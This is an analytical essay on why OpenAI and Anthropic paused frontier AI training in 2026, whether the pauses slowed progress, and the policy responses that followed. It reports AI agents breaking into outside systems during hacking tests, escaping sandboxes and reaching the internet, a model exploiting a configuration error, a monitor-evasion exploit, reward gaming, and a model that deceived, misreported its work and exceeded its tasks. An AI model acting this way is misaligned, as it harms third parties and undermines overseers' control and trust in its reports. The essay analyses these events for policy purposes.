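In July, OpenAI agents in an internal hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August. The post gives no dates for the two weeks, but the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) puts the start in July.

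By 7 August OpenAI had another reason for caution, because its next model, Astra, seemed able to find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without human help. That is the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The article says this could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability.

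OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for later versions of Astra, and restarted the big run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller runs and work on customer products continued throughout the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

In September, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Early reports therefore linked the pause to those incidents, but OpenAI later attributed it to the configuration error. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the 11-day pause ended on 1 October.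 It therefore began on 20 September, five days before the announcement.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents used.

On 28 September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. By mid-November Epoch AI's staff were trying out GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers probably waited only weeks for a better model.

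### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's pauses began earlier, in February, when it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which had started to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments, the tasks a model practises on, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff had been producing environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed them before using those environments again. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

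On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests run by an outside contractor. It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and withdrew higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month from April | All, after repairs |
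| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in July and August | Smaller runs first, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The run itself, though some small experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Up to several weeks after the July incidents | The tests and most training by 31 August |
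| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved on 28 September | A newer version was in testers' hands by mid-November |

Anthropic did not say when its last high-risk environments would return, and some of them were waiting for a manual review. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that each company stopped only the parts of its work that it could not trust.

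### Why they paused

Safety findings best explain the timing of the pauses. Each pause followed a specific discovery, and work restarted as the company fixed the problem. Anthropic's April freeze came three months before the Hugging Face breach, so neither the breach nor the public reaction to it can have caused the freeze. Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in looking careful, but outsiders have confirmed some of the weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

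OpenAI's slowdown on Astra may have been less voluntary than it looks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so ignoring the Critical level in OpenAI's framework might have been unlawful. But OpenAI writes that framework and can change it, and was already rewriting it by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

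Official inquiries match the timing of the pauses less well. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the breach in September, after OpenAI's August pause had ended. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into several AI companies became public on 30 September, though Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The commission's inquiry could have influenced the August pauses if the companies knew about it, but neither company mentions it in its account.

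Liability is a more plausible motive. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another breach during training could have brought more claims. Pending bills may also have mattered, since Congress has less reason to create a power to stop developers if they stop voluntarily. But Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, which would be odd if it had paused mainly to avoid them.

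Customers and investors probably influenced how the companies paused more than whether they did. Both companies were preparing to go public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes, and OpenAI protected the products that earn its revenue. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and commercial interests coincided, because a business can hardly hand work to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did.

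### Whether the frontier slowed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to the earlier trend. This is weak evidence that the pauses were harmless, because the run OpenAI held back was for later versions of Astra. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, had probably finished training well before the pauses were announced. Any delay would mostly affect the models that came next. Both companies had newer models at the top of the index by mid-November, so any delay was probably short.

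OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, a 25-day delay to its best models would have left them about 1 point lower, a difference too small to detect with the index. The true delay was probably shorter because some training continued in August, although preparing for the new controls may have slowed other research.

The new safeguards could delay progress more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to the compute it uses. A developer with a fixed amount of compute, all of it monitored, could do about 17% less work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year, which would make up the loss in about two months. If the overhead stayed at 20%, progress would be delayed once and then continue at its old rate. The yearly pace would fall only if monitoring took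 a larger share with each new model.

Experts told Fortune that the investigation had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, equal to at most about three hours of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

The pauses were short and had little effect on customers. This may be because the problems were quick to fix, or because neither company could stop for longer without falling behind its rivals.

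Suppose companies A and B have each finished a new model, and both believe that three more months of safety work would be wise. If one releases its model while the other waits, it takes customers worth $6 billion from the other. Each early release also creates a risk of a serious accident, with an average cost of $4 billion to each company, because the public would lose trust in both. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with both waiting.

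| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −$10bn; B: +$2bn |
| A releases now | A: +$2bn; B: −$10bn | A: −$8bn; B: −$8bn |

If B waits, A gains $2 billion by releasing now. If B releases, A loses $8 billion by releasing too, but $10 billion by waiting. So A releases now either way, and so does B. Each loses $8 billion, though both would have preferred that both wait. The earlier example of two rivals had the same structure, but those companies only wasted money on training. Here they also take a risk that both consider too high, and the table leaves out the harm to anyone else.

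The government could change this result by fining early releases. With a fine of $3 billion per release, A would lose $1 billion by releasing if B waited. If B released, A would lose $11 billion by releasing too, but $10 billion by waiting. Both would therefore wait, and neither would pay the fine. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can charge for a violation of SB 53, would not change the result.

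The example also shows why a company may still pause alone. If A learned after a breach that its own early release would cost it $7 billion on average instead of $4 billion, it would do better to wait whatever B did. A shorter pause would also be easier to justify. If customers leave at a steady rate, a two-week wait would lose A about $0.9 billion, less than a three-month wait would, and that could be worth paying to avoid a second breach. The pauses of 2026 fit this pattern, as they followed incidents that made the danger to the company itself clearer, and most lasted weeks.

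A pause can also hurt a company less than one would expect from the table, because customers do not leave as soon as a rival releases something. OpenAI announced its August pause before Anthropic disclosed its own, so it apparently did not need a public promise from its main rival before stopping. It is less clear what a company would do if the fix took a year.

### The calls for a coordinated slowdown

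Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training, even alone, if it could not make a powerful model safe enough. Under version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, so the promise was weaker than it sounded.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "no hard commitments" and a risk report every three to six months. The change fits the example of A and B, since a company far ahead can wait without losing many customers, but a company level with its rivals cannot. Anthropic still stopped some of its training that summer, so narrow pauses did not depend on the old promise.

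By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for more coordination on the speed of development. In an August post, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which requires government involvement and a way to verify that everyone complies. The company supports putting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for industry-wide pacing in place as soon as possible.

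Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". The evaluators matter for coordination because one company will only wait if it can tell that another is waiting too, but their presence alone would not make either company wait.

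OpenAI has been more specific about the law. In *Pacing our model development*, it asked for national rules and also asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. Two years earlier, one of its executives had warned that SB 1047 might slow progress. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the breach, or because it already does the monitoring and wants its rivals to pay for it too. Whatever its motive, a rule that solved the problem in the example would be the same.

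### Opposition to a slowdown

Trump rejects the idea mainly because of China. He told reporters in September that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", and he accused those who want to of trying to stop American progress. His objection about China is strong against a rule that binds only American companies, because a Chinese developer could then release while the American ones wait.

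The effect of a slowdown on the American lead over China depends on its length. In early September, GPT-6 Astra was nearly 9 points ahead of the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, or about seven and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. If every American developer stopped improving its models for three months while Chinese developers kept improving at that rate, the lead would shrink by about 40%. An 11-day pause would shrink it by about 5%. A year-long slowdown would eliminate the lead unless China slowed too. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but this falls well short of an agreement on the pace of development.

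Mark Zuckerberg doubts that the industry needs to slow down together. He pointed out in September that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. The delay, like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, is evidence that a company can act alone. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses fewer sales when a model is late than a company that depends on selling access to models would.

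Other critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. In the earlier example of two rivals, each would have been $10 billion better off if neither had trained a new model. An agreement to slow down could therefore be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. American competition law restricts such deals between rivals for this reason, and companies would probably need the government's approval for any agreement that limited their output. Anthropic seems to recognise this, as it asked for a "lawful" mechanism.

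Safety rules could also keep new companies out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that expensive safeguards will raise the barrier to building frontier models. The effect depends on the type of cost. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs raises them by the same proportion for large and small developers. But if a secure research environment costs every developer about the same to build, it burdens small developers most, as complying with state laws does. A rule that exempts small developers, or gives them shared secure facilities, would do less to protect the largest developers from competition.

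The suspicion explains some of the companies' requests better than it explains their actions. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not burden any rival and probably helped Anthropic. But a company can sincerely fear an accident and also want rules that suit it, so legislators have to judge each proposal by its effects rather than the company's motives.

### The White House accord

The administration responded with the voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

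The accord's controls address the kind of failure that led to the pauses. According to Crowell & Moring, the companies agreed to monitor models during training for risks such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent the models from gaining unintended access to other systems. But the accord sets no pace, no conditions that require a pause and no penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had already put much of the monitoring in place by the end of August, so for them the accord mainly adds an outside auditor and a board committee. It could add more at companies that had less monitoring in place.

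The accord had no public timetable for two months. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a first meeting of an independent board committee. As of 4 December no deadline has passed, so it is too early to judge compliance.

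In the example of A and B, A's auditor gives B a reason to wait only if B can learn what the auditor found, so reporting privately to A's board is not enough. OpenAI's experience with METR and Redwood also shows the limits of outside review without enforcement. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but by late October the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

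When the accord was signed, the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg said at the White House that companies need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. That need gives a company a reason to welcome audits even if it opposes a slowdown.

Congress may not wait for the results. Lau and colleagues report that when Democrats take control in January, they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would work against a company that refused to stop a dangerous release. In the example, both companies would rather wait, but each releases because it expects the other to. The power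 would help less there unless officials used it against both companies at once, before an accident.
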